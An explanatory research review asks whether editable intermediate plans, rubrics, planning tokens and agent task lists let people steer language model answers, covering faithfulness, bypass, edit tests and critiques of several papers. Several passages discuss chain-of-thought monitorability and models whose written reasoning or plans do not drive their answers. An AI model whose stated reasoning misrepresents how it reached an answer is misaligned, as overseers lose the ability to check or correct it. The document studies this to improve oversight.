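# Do readable intermediate plans give people control over language model reasoning?

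## Plans, reasoning text and what control would mean

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models with further training in following instructions. Before answering a hard question, a language model can write a numbered plan, a list of smaller questions or a checklist. An intermediate plan is text that the model writes or receives before answering and that sets out how to reach the answer.

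Most such plans are in ordinary words, so people can read them, and many systems also let people change them. The operator is the person who reads, edits or approves the plan to steer the model. The operator has control if a change to the plan alters the model's output in the way the operator intended. An edit that changes the output in an unintended way does not meet this condition, and neither does a plan that just happens to match the output.

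### How a model's own text affects what comes next

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a hypothetical model that is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and "the" is now the most likely next token.

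Those earlier tokens include the user's words and the model's own. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely first token is "Charles", and after that the most likely next token is "Darwin". If someone replaced "Charles" with "Alfred", the model would have to continue from "Alfred". Changing a plan can change an answer for the same reason, because the plan is part of the text from which the model computes everything after it.

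A further reason lies in how the networks are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. While a transformer works on a token, information moves only up through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that only a written token can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where the next step of a calculation can start from it. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as memory, much as paper does in long multiplication. Shorter calculations don't need the text, and even on hard problems, some of the reasoning that matters may never appear in it.

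The network can also represent something it will write later, and this representation can shape the words that come before it, which is called latent planning. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives the example of a rhyme word chosen before the line that leads up to it is written. A latent plan is separate from any written plan and may differ from it.

A chain of thought is free-form text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For example, if Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, a model asked how many they have together might write, "Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so she has 7, so together they have 12." The model chooses each step as it carries it out. An intermediate plan sets out the approach, often before the model does any of the work. The two can overlap, since a long chain of thought may well contain a plan.

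Almost any instruction-following model will produce a chain of thought on request, but a reasoning model is trained to write a long one before its answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, an ordinary model's reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In a reasoning model, training mostly rewards the final result and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that result. The reasoning text is then more likely to help produce the answer, though this training doesn't require it to be complete or easy to follow.

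### Forms of plan

The simplest form of plan is a numbered list of steps. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) obtains one just by changing the instruction. Instead of the usual chain-of-thought request, "Let's think step by step", its prompt asks the model to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and then "carry out the plan". For the apples problem, the plan might be: 1. Work out how many apples Anna has. 2. Add Elsa's apples to Anna's.

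A plan can also take the form of sub-questions. The apple problem comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), which breaks it into "How many apples does Anna have?" and "How many apples do they have together?" In the full version of the method, one prompt produces the list of sub-questions. Further prompts put these to the model one at a time, each with the earlier answers attached. An operator could in principle intervene between any two of these prompts.

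Programs are a stricter form of plan. The model writes a few lines of Python, such as `elsa = 5`, `anna = elsa + 2`, `print(elsa + anna)`, and an interpreter (ordinary software that runs code) produces the answer. If the operator changes the 2 to a 3, the interpreter prints 13, whatever the model would have answered by itself. A database query can work the same way. To check the claim that France won exactly two medals, the query would count the rows for France in a table with one row per medal and compare the count with 2.

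It matters a good deal whether software or the model executes the program or query. In some set-ups, the model writes the query and then writes what it takes the result to be, without any software running the query. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of this kind, including one where the plan is an execution trace, a line-by-line record of the values in a piece of code. In its example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the trace lists x = 3 and y = 4, and the model then writes 8. Changing y to 7 in the trace should give 14, but without software to do the calculation, this depends on the model reading the trace.

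Special planning tokens are the least readable form. In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) add new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to write some of them before each step of its reasoning. In one version, the token stands for the arithmetic operation in the step, so both steps of the apple problem would begin with the token for addition. In another, an algorithm clusters the steps of the training solutions by how the network represents them, and each token stands for a cluster. An operator can see that a step began with the token for cluster 3, but somebody would have to study many examples to find out what the steps in that cluster have in common.

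The last form is the plan used by an agent, which is a model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model can use a tool to search files, run commands or browse the web, then see the result and choose its next action. An agent's plan is often a task list. For a bug in a calendar program, the list might be to reproduce the error, find the code that reads dates, correct it and run the tests. Plan adherence is how far the agent's actions carry out the steps of its plan.

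Control has also become a practical question with agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode that normally blocks changes to source files until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it. After approving it, the user can either keep checking each edit by hand or switch to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead. Auto mode is also the default on three of Anthropic's subscription plans. xAI's *Plan Mode* and Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describe similar approval steps. A user who would once have checked every command can now review one page beforehand, and the value of that review depends on how closely the commands follow the plan.

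### A rubric with one disputed mark

Checklists and rubrics are the cleanest test case. A checklist is a set of items to mark true or false, and a rubric attaches points to the items. Engineers call it schema-guided reasoning when a model must fill in a fixed structure like this before it gives a decision. Somov and colleagues imagine a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher who adjusts a rubric, and expects the decision to reflect the change.

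Suppose a model grades a student's answer in chemistry. The question is why removing a fifth electron from a silicon atom takes so much more energy than removing the third or the fourth. The model marks each item of the rubric, then writes a score out of 8. It marks the last item false. The teacher reads the student's answer, disagrees, and changes that mark to true. (The question comes from a real set of graded chemistry answers; the weights and marks are only an illustration.)

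| Rubric item | Points | Model's mark | After the teacher's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer electrons means less repulsion between them | 1 | True | True |
| The third and fourth electrons feel the same core charge | 1 | True | True |
| The third and fourth electrons come from the same shell | 2 | True | True |
| The fifth electron comes from a shell closer to the nucleus | 2 | True | True |
| The answer correctly links potential energy to ionization energy | 2 | False | True |
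| Score the rubric implies | 8 possible | 6 | 8 |

The score is the sum of wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of points for item i and mᵢ is 1 when the mark is true and 0 when it is false. Changing the mark on an item worth 2 from false to true should therefore raise a score of 6 to 8. An edit test makes a change like this to the plan, keeps the question fixed and checks whether the answer changes as the edit implies.

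Before the edit, the true items added up to 6 and the model wrote 6. This agreement between the answer and the model's own unedited plan is called self-consistency here, though much of the literature uses the term for a method that samples many chains of thought and takes a majority vote. Self-consistency is weak evidence that the model used the plan, because the student's answer is still in the text next to the rubric. The model could have added up the marks, or it could have assessed the student's answer as a whole, arrived at 6, and filled in the rubric to match. The second route, which goes directly from the question to the answer and not through the plan, is called bypass. Faithfulness is the opposite case, in which the answer depends causally on the written plan or reasoning.

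After the edit, a faithful model would give a score of 8. Another 6 suggests bypass, although the model might have considered the teacher's mark and overridden it based on the student's answer. Either way, the teacher has no control over the grade. A score of 7 would be stranger. It would suggest that the edit had some effect but the model then added the marks incorrectly, which is more an arithmetic error than a failure to attend to the rubric. The teacher still would not get the intended grade.

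### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who call a plan "interpretable" or "controllable" may have any of these in mind:

- Can a person read the plan?
- Does the model use it?
- Does the person understand how the model uses it?
- Does editing it improve the outcome?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The rubric is in plain English, and a teacher can read every mark on it, but if the score stays at 6 after the edit, the teacher has learned little from the rubric about where the score came from. Similarly, an agent's task list may clearly end with "run the tests" while the log of its actions contains no test run.

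Now suppose the model does use the rubric and always adds up the points correctly. A teacher who assumes that every item is worth one point will expect the edit to produce a 7 and will be puzzled by the 8. The model followed the plan, but the teacher misunderstood how the plan determines the score. Checking the weights would explain the result here, but few plans come with an explicit rule for turning steps into answers. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, make the general point that reasoning can be accurate or faithful and still leave readers unable to find an error in it or see what each part is for. It can also lead them to trust it too much or too little. Calibrated trust means trusting the plan or the result when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, but a well-organized plan could easily raise trust in both cases.

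A yes to one question also does not require a yes to the one before it. For example, a model might depend heavily on its cluster tokens even though hardly anyone can read them.

Finally, suppose the teacher understands the rubric completely and the model follows it exactly. The teacher changes the last mark from false to true, and the score becomes 8, as intended. If the student never explained the link between potential energy and ionization energy, the model's "false" was correct and the teacher's control has made the grade wrong. Whether control improves results depends on whether the operator knows better than the model about the step being changed.

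Results can also improve without any control. For example, an operator might rewrite two steps of an agent's plan, and the agent might ignore the new steps but succeed just because it tried again. This would look like successful steering to the operator. To tell the difference, the operator would need to compare the result with what happens when the agent retries with its old plan.

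## Why an editable plan might give control, and what must hold for it to work

### The case for plans

The simplest argument for plans is that they give people less to read. A reasoning model may write several pages on a small problem, while a plan for the same problem might fit in five lines, which an operator can check in two minutes.

The operator also sees the plan before the model does the work. Suppose an agent plans to fix a calendar bug by rewriting the code that reads dates, and the operator knows that three other programs depend on that code. Changing one line of the plan takes much less work than undoing the rewrite. The agent couldn't have known about the other programs if nobody had mentioned them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for interpretability to gaps like this, which they call incompleteness.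 People can't write down everything they want from a system, or every way it could fail, so they want to see its reasons as well as its outputs.

Plans also divide a task into parts, and some parts are easier to judge than the whole. A radiologist may be certain that an X-ray shows bone spurs but less certain how severe the arthritis is. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two ways to use such knowledge in image classifiers. The radiologist can correct the classifier's mistake about the spurs, or tell it about them beforehand as a hint. Either way, the final prediction should improve, as long as it depends on the judgment about the spurs.

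### Two routes from question to answer

Call the question x, the plan m and the answer y. For a model that writes a plan and then an answer,

p(m, y | x) = p(m | x) p(y | x, m).

Here p(m | x) is the probability that the model writes plan m for question x, and p(y | x, m) is the probability that it then gives answer y. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds even if the plan has no effect on the answer. When an operator replaces m with an edited plan m*, the answer comes from p(y | x, m*), and p(m | x) no longer matters. Control therefore depends on how p(y | x, m) changes when m changes and x stays the same.

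At one extreme, complete bypass, p(y | x, m) = p(y | x) for every plan, so editing the plan has no effect. At the other extreme, p(y | x, m) = p(y | m), and the question affects the answer only through the plan. A language model that answers from a prose plan is usually somewhere in between, because the text it continues contains both the question and the plan. Self-consistency can't show where a model is in that range, even if rubrics and scores match closely across a class.

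In statistics, a mediator is a variable that passes on the effect of a cause. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the direct effect as the effect that remains when all the mediators are held constant. The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because no variable can be held constant to leave only that effect. Pearl instead keeps the cause unchanged and gives the mediator the value it would have had under a different cause. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models by pairing a problem with the reasoning for an altered version of it.

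The same swap works with rubrics. Suppose the model writes a rubric and a score of 6 for one student's answer, and another rubric and a score of 8 for a second student's answer. We can then give the model the first answer with the second rubric. If it writes 8, the rubric accounts for the whole two-point difference, and if it writes 6, the rubric accounts for none of it.

However, direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. For example, a model might give a score of 8 only if the student's answer and the rubric both support it. Swapping only the rubric or only the answer then leaves the score at 6, but swapping both raises it to 8. So a failed edit doesn't prove that the rubric plays no part, though the teacher, who can change only the rubric, still can't raise the score.

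Somov and colleagues describe their edit tests in terms of Pearl's "front-door" structure. That structure requires x to affect the answer only through m, but their models also see x when they answer. The tests are still informative because the experimenters change m themselves, so they don't have to assume that x has no direct effect on the answer.

### Plans that are the only route

Running the plan as a program in an interpreter can close the direct route from problem to answer. In the apples example, the interpreter receives only three lines of Python, not the word problem, so p(y | x, m) = p(y | m). The rules of Python then fix the output, so changing 2 to 3 had to give 13.

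No such rule governs the prose step "Add Elsa's apples to Anna's." The network carrying it out also receives the original question, and nothing outside the network checks which numbers it added. An instruction to follow the plan exactly may help, but it is only more text for the same network to process.

Even with a program, a few things have to go right:

- The edited program has to reach the interpreter. Somov and colleagues gave models a tool that calculates the score from a rubric, but the model still had to copy the marks into its request. It could have sent its own old marks instead of the edited ones, though in most of their tests this was rare.
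- The output has to reach the user. If the model writes the final message itself, it can receive 13 from the interpreter and still report 12.
- The program has to contain the reasoning. A model could work out the answer inside the network and write `print(12)`. The program would then be the only route to the answer, but the operator would have nothing useful to edit.

Software can calculate the rubric score from the marks and the points alone, but most prose plans leave out information that the answer needs. A model can't follow "Work out how many apples Anna has", for example, without seeing the numbers in the question. Software therefore can't hide the question once the plan is finished, and the model can still bypass the plan by answering directly from the question. A plan detailed enough to replace the question would take longer to read, which would defeat part of its purpose.

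### When editing pays

Even a model that follows edits perfectly is only as good as the edits. Let q be the chance that the plan is wrong, d the chance that the operator repairs a wrong plan, h the chance that the operator spoils a good one, and f the chance that the model follows the edit. Repairs add fqd to the share of correct answers, and spoiled plans subtract f(1 − q)h. The net gain is

f[qd − (1 − q)h].

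Take 1,000 tasks with q = 0.3, h = 0.05 and f = 0.6, and compare an operator who repairs 40% of wrong plans with one who repairs 10%. (All the numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | d = 0.4 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong plans repaired | 120 | 30 |
| Good plans spoiled | 35 | 35 |
| Answers gained | 72 | 18 |
| Answers lost | 21 | 21 |
| Net change | +51 | −3 |

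Accuracy rises by 5.1 percentage points with the better operator and falls by 0.3 points with the worse one. Even a 5% chance of spoiling a good plan matters, because there are more than twice as many good plans as bad ones.

The value of f affects how much editing helps or hurts, but not whether it helps. Making the model more obedient would only increase the damage done by the worse operator. Editing helps when d is greater than h(1 − q)/q, which is about 12% here. If a better model wrote wrong plans only 10% of the time, the operator would have to repair 45% of them to break even. An operator who improves a weak model's results could therefore, with the same skill, make a stronger model's results worse.

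The value of d also depends on which plans are wrong. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that human supervision may always have some advantage if a model makes mistakes on cases that people get right. In that situation d is high, but it could be close to zero if the model fails on the same cases the operator gets wrong.

One strong assumption in the calculation is that, without an edit, the answer is right exactly when the plan is right. A model that bypasses its plan can get the right answer from a wrong plan, and repairing the plan then gains nothing. Another is that f is the same for good and bad edits. Somov and colleagues found that models more often followed edits that introduced errors than edits that corrected them. If the model followed 50% of repairs and 80% of harmful edits, the better operator's gain would fall from 5.1 points to 3.2. With those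 two rates swapped, the gain would be larger than if the model followed every edit, so some resistance to edits can be useful. The formula also leaves out partial repairs, the operator's time and the chance that running the model again would change the answer.

### Readable variables with hidden contents

Research on image classifiers suggests that closing the direct route may not be enough. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied two-part networks. For an X-ray, the first part scores several concepts, such as bone spurs, and the second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can overwrite it and get a new prediction.

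But a score such as 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or no. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the X-ray network to one concept at a time and trained both parts together. Its error in grading arthritis was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the true value of the same concept did worse, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The network must have been passing other information about the X-ray through the score, which researchers call leakage. The network's advantage largely disappeared when Margeloiu and colleagues trained the second part separately on true concept values, and they suggest that separate training may be the only method that works as intended.

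Leakage can also happen by accident. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score each remaining picture for just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. Neither concept is true of any picture, so the second network should do no better than a coin toss, but it was right 69% of the time. This happened because the score for "is a 4" reflects how much a picture looks like a 4, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0. Strict yes-or-no concepts do not fully prevent leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless ones could reveal a surprising amount about the pictures.

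A concept's score may also hold other information, which editing the score would change. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training part of a network to predict a concept doesn't stop that part from representing other things. They add a training penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that component j carries about the input beyond its own concept.

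The wording, order and level of detail of a written plan could carry information much as decimals do. A model might write longer comments next to its marks when a student's answer is strong, and then base the score partly on the length of the comments. A teacher who changed a mark but left the comments alone would then change the score less than expected. This is only an analogy, because the leakage experiments used classifiers, not language models.

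Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage doesn't have to reduce control. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a classifier that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. The proposed solution is to let extra information through, but also train the classifier to predict correctly after someone replaces all its concept scores with the true values. In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, a classifier with 500 additional unlabelled channels reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for a strict bottleneck. Correcting the leaky classifier's concept scores still improved its predictions. Without the additional training, corrections to some leaky classifiers had almost no effect.

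This is good evidence that corrections can be useful even when a side route exists. However, the corrections in this training are always true, so the classifier learns to benefit from an expert who is right about the picture and may not follow an edit that contradicts the picture. The training should raise f in the earlier calculation for repairs, which is what accuracy requires, but that is not enough for an operator who wants the model to accept an unusual judgment.

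### Plausible plans and human-sounding text

A sensible-looking plan is weak evidence that editing it will work. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

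Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can't establish faithfulness, because people who can't see how the model works can only judge plausibility. Better decisions by users can't establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with meaningful words highlighted and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. A tidy plan could help people in the same way if models happened to write tidier plans for questions they answer correctly.

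They also think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or even single inputs. The f in the calculation above is a crude measure of this kind. A five-line plan can leave out nearly all of what the network does and still be worth editing, as long as the edits change the answer in the right way.

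Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further and object to treating reasoning text as thought at all. Reasoning models learn from human writing, so their text sounds like a person working through a problem, but training usually rewards only the final answer. They argue that when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in the text, so the word is no evidence of a sudden insight. They suggest that the text may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. Part of their evidence is that some models trained on reasoning from the wrong problems still solve problems well.

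The "aha" argument seems right about insight, but a single added token can still matter a great deal, for example by holding the result of a calculation. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that these tokens change the probabilities of what follows. On their view, editing the text should have some effect, but the effect might have little to do with what the edit means. An edit test can check whether the meaning matters. If changing "false" to "true" raises the score by exactly that item's points, across many rubrics with different point values, it is hard to explain the result unless the model uses what the marks mean.

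Their objection also applies to some plans more than others. They exempt tool requests, which have to make sense to outside software, and they accept that reasoning text can sometimes be meaningful. A rubric that goes to a calculator is close to a tool request, while a prose plan followed by more prose is closer to what they criticize. Where trust matters, they recommend checking the solution instead of the reasoning. That is good advice when someone can check the solution, but an operator who approves a plan to delete files has to decide before there is a result to check.

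### Defining interpretability for a purpose

Lipton argues that "interpretable" covers several ideas, so anyone who uses the word should say which one they mean. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. The five-item rubric has both properties if software adds up the points. With 500 items, each mark would still make sense, but few teachers would want to check the sum. Similarly, a person can understand every step of a prose plan and still be unable to calculate what the network will answer.

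Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for tests that match the purpose. The most direct test has experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether they do it better. A cheaper test gives people a simplified task. The cheapest uses no people and measures a proxy, such as plan length, which is reasonable only if earlier studies with people have validated the proxy.

One of their simplified tasks closely resembles an operator's job. The experimenter shows a person an input, an explanation and the model's output, and asks what would have to change to produce a different output. For example, a teacher who sees a rubric with a score of 6 and wants an 8 should answer that the last mark must become true. Running the model with that mark changed would show whether the teacher was right.

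## What papers claiming interpretable plans have measured

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Researchers who call an AI method explainable rarely report checking whether people understand its explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of scientific papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified a study with human participants in 128 of them, or 0.7%.

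The count comes from two keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The first found papers with words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or with the abbreviation XAI. The second kept only those that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people scored each paper. The team discarded 16 as off topic and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237.

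This search can miss many relevant papers. Its terms don't include "user study" or "participants", so the second step would exclude an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 doctors" unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where there may be no users to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%.

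Other counts suggest that the error could be about that large. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyzed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. A survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers and found user studies in 11%, even though it excluded human-computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common. The samples differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, but by all these counts most papers have no human study.

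Many of the studies are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and several others had only two or three experts. Some studies only asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on the reasoning text to make a system more interpretable or safer, and that this share has not fallen over time.

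None of these surveys shows how many papers tested control. A study with people can show whether they understand a plan, but testing control by editing the plan requires no participants, so a paper could test control thoroughly and still count as having no human study. Finding out how many did requires checking the individual papers.

### Planning tokens

*Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* is a useful early case, because Wang and colleagues compared readable and unreadable plans in the same models. They started with problems that came with worked solutions and split each solution into steps, one per line. They then labelled every step in one of three ways:

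- **By arithmetic operator.** A step with two operations gets two tokens. This is easy to read, but it separates steps that do the same thing in different ways, such as doubling a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying by 2. It also doesn't work for questions without arithmetic.
- **By K-means.** A language model reads the whole example, and the network's internal representation of each step becomes a list of numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, sorts these lists into groups around central points. Each step gets the token for the nearest center.
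- **By SQ-VAE.** A small network compresses each representation into a mixture of a few cluster centers and tries to rebuild the original from the mixture. Training adjusts the network and the centers to make the rebuilt version more accurate. Each step then gets the token for the center with the largest share.

Next, they put these tokens into the worked solutions and fine-tuned language models on them, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The training maximizes the probability

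p(t₁, r₁, t₂, r₂, …, y | x),

where x is the question, tᵢ is the planning token for step i, rᵢ is the text of that step and y is the answer. (In practice, each t was a short run of tokens, usually six.) Because t₁ comes before r₁, the model learns to choose a type of step first and then write the step. On a new question, it produces both by itself.

Extra tokens could help just by letting the model do more computation. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained a version with the same generic type of token before every step. Across four problem sets, Llama 2 7B averaged 34.9% correct with ordinary fine-tuning, 35.5% with the generic type and 37.8% with SQ-VAE tokens. So 2.3 points of the 2.9-point gain came from having different tokens for different steps.

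The operator tokens can only be compared on the three sets of math problems. These are the averages for those sets, in percent correct:

| Tokens before each step | Readable? | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.1 | 31.0 |
| Generic | No | 27.7 | 32.8 |
| Arithmetic operator | Yes | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| K-means | No | 28.8 | 34.0 |
| SQ-VAE | No | 29.4 | 34.3 |

With the larger model, the readable tokens did worse than no tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the less interpretable tokens consistently did better, and suggest making those tokens more interpretable as future work. These results don't prove that readability itself reduces accuracy, because four operators are a crude way to sort competition math problems, and a readable scheme with better categories might have done as well as the clusters.

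Wang and colleagues write that the tokens give "better control" over long chains of reasoning. Their evidence is that accuracy improved most on problems with many steps. They also found fewer mistakes in arithmetic and in copying facts from the question. "Control" here seems to mean that the model's reasoning stays on course, which is a reasonable use of the word but doesn't involve a person directing the model.

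Wang and colleagues also measured the tokens themselves in two ways. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. SQ-VAE tokens received an average attention weight of 0.0070, compared with 0.0043 for ordinary tokens and 0.0009 for generic ones, though Wang and colleagues accept that attention is a debatable measure of importance. They also tested how easily a small classifier could tell from the text of a step which cluster it belonged to. The classifier did better with SQ-VAE clusters than with K-means clusters, so the SQ-VAE clusters correspond more closely to differences in the text. But a classifier can learn a boundary without anyone knowing what the steps on each side have in common.

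In these papers, nobody tested whether changing a plan token changes the model's next step. The obvious test is to stop the model just after it writes the token for addition, replace it with the token for multiplication, and check whether the next step multiplies. Operator tokens would suit this test well because the intended effect of each edit is clear.

The comparison with generic tokens is the paper's best evidence that the model uses its plan tokens, but the result has another possible explanation. Learning to predict which type of step comes next might have improved the network during training, so that it solves problems better even if it ignores the tokens it writes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but swapping the plan tokens would.

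### Plans for a simulated user

*PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the operator's situation. Its models show a step-by-step plan before doing most of their reasoning, so that a user can intervene before a model spends a long time on a wrong approach. Training began with about 125 examples that alternate hidden reasoning with visible messages. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for using this format, writing correct code and producing a plan that another language model rated as helpful.

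The tests used a language model in place of human users. This simulated user saw the question and the plan but not the hidden reasoning. In one version, it picked the best of five plans. In another, it accepted or rejected one plan at a time, and after a rejection the model being tested wrote a new plan with the rejected ones in view. The simulated user never edited a plan. Rejecting plans gives limited control, because an operator who rejects a plan to rewrite the date-reading code can't tell the model what to do instead.

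The table shows average accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model on math, coding, database queries and reading comprehension, with two limits on the number of tokens:

| Method | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Plan first | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Plan first, with rejection of plans | 64.8 | 65.4 |

With the higher limit, the last method's lead over the first shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.9. Many of the ordinary runs had reached the lower limit before finishing. The plan-first models reasoned more briefly, which is useful when tokens or time are scarce but has little to do with whether anyone can steer them.

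The effect of rejection is more relevant because it is measured on the same trained model with and without a simulated user. At the lower limit, rejecting plans raised accuracy from 61.6% to 64.8%. Letting the simulated user reject finished answers instead gave 63.6%, so much of the gain might have come from trying again. Rejecting the same number of plans at random could have shown how much the judgments about plans contributed.

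Liang and colleagues also report a success rate of 81.6%, which they label accuracy, for tasks whose first plan was rejected. But on three of the four benchmarks, the success rate is exactly the sum of the approval rates on the first and second retries. For math, it is 86.6%, the sum of 60.8% and 25.8%. The success rate therefore seems to measure how often the simulated user approved a new plan, whether or not the final answer was right.

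One sample output shows what a real operator could add. The model had to find which customer had the lowest consumption in 2012 in "LAM". It planned to join the monthly consumption table to the gas station table using the gas station ID, but the consumption table has only a customer ID, a date and an amount. The model followed its plan and wrote a query that can't run. Someone who knew the database could have corrected that line of the plan in a few seconds, which might have led to a working query. The experiments didn't include such edits, and Liang and colleagues name studies with people as an important next step.

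### Guidance that nobody can read

A plan can improve accuracy without being in words. In *PILOT*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small helper network to turn a question into a vector, a long list of numbers, which they insert partway through a language model's layers. They call this latent guidance, which, unlike latent planning, comes from outside the model.

The helper learns from written hints. For math problems that the language model had failed, a stronger model wrote a hint of one or two sentences, without numbers or steps. Zheng and colleagues kept the hints that led to a correct solution and recorded the language model's internal state as it read them. The helper learned to produce a similar state from the question alone, and then trained further on correct solutions. They compared it with two kinds of written guidance, using Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are percentages correct:

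| Guidance | Competition math (MATH500) | School math (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 88.25 | 71.34 | 57.60 |
| Hint written by a stronger model | 72.60 | 89.31 | 73.29 | 54.00 |
| Hint written by the model itself, after training | 72.20 | 87.95 | 70.81 | 55.00 |
| Latent guidance | 75.24 | 89.17 | 77.44 | 61.60 |

Latent guidance did best except on the school problems, where the stronger model's hints did slightly better. On MBPP, those hints reduced accuracy by 3.6 points.

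Zheng and colleagues blame a "text-level information bottleneck", meaning that the small model has to interpret the hint and then follow it while also writing the solution. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck, because the model given the stronger model's hints wasn't trained to use them, and the trained model had to write its own hints. A fairer test of written plans would train the model to follow good hints and then supply them. Even so, the results point to a practical problem for operators. If hidden guidance is more accurate and adds almost no delay, developers have a reason to use it instead of a plan that people can read and change.

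In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors from one position to the next instead of writing out its steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that these vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. They showed that a simple mathematical transformation turns the vectors into something close to the internal states of a model that writes its steps out. They then used this and related findings to adjust the vectors in five ways, without retraining the models.

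Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which Chang and colleagues call "a strong validation" of their interpretation. The best support for that claim is that all 120 comparisons, across three models, two kinds of latent reasoning and four sets of questions, favored the adjusted vectors. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the comparisons were independent, but many share the same questions and models.

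The gains are small. An increase of 1.8 points on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K is about 24 more correct answers. Chang and colleagues chose the strength of each adjustment by trying several values on what they describe as separate validation problems, but the accuracies they report for this tuning are identical to the main test results, so they may have tuned the adjustments on the test problems. They also don't report how much random adjustments of the same size change accuracy.

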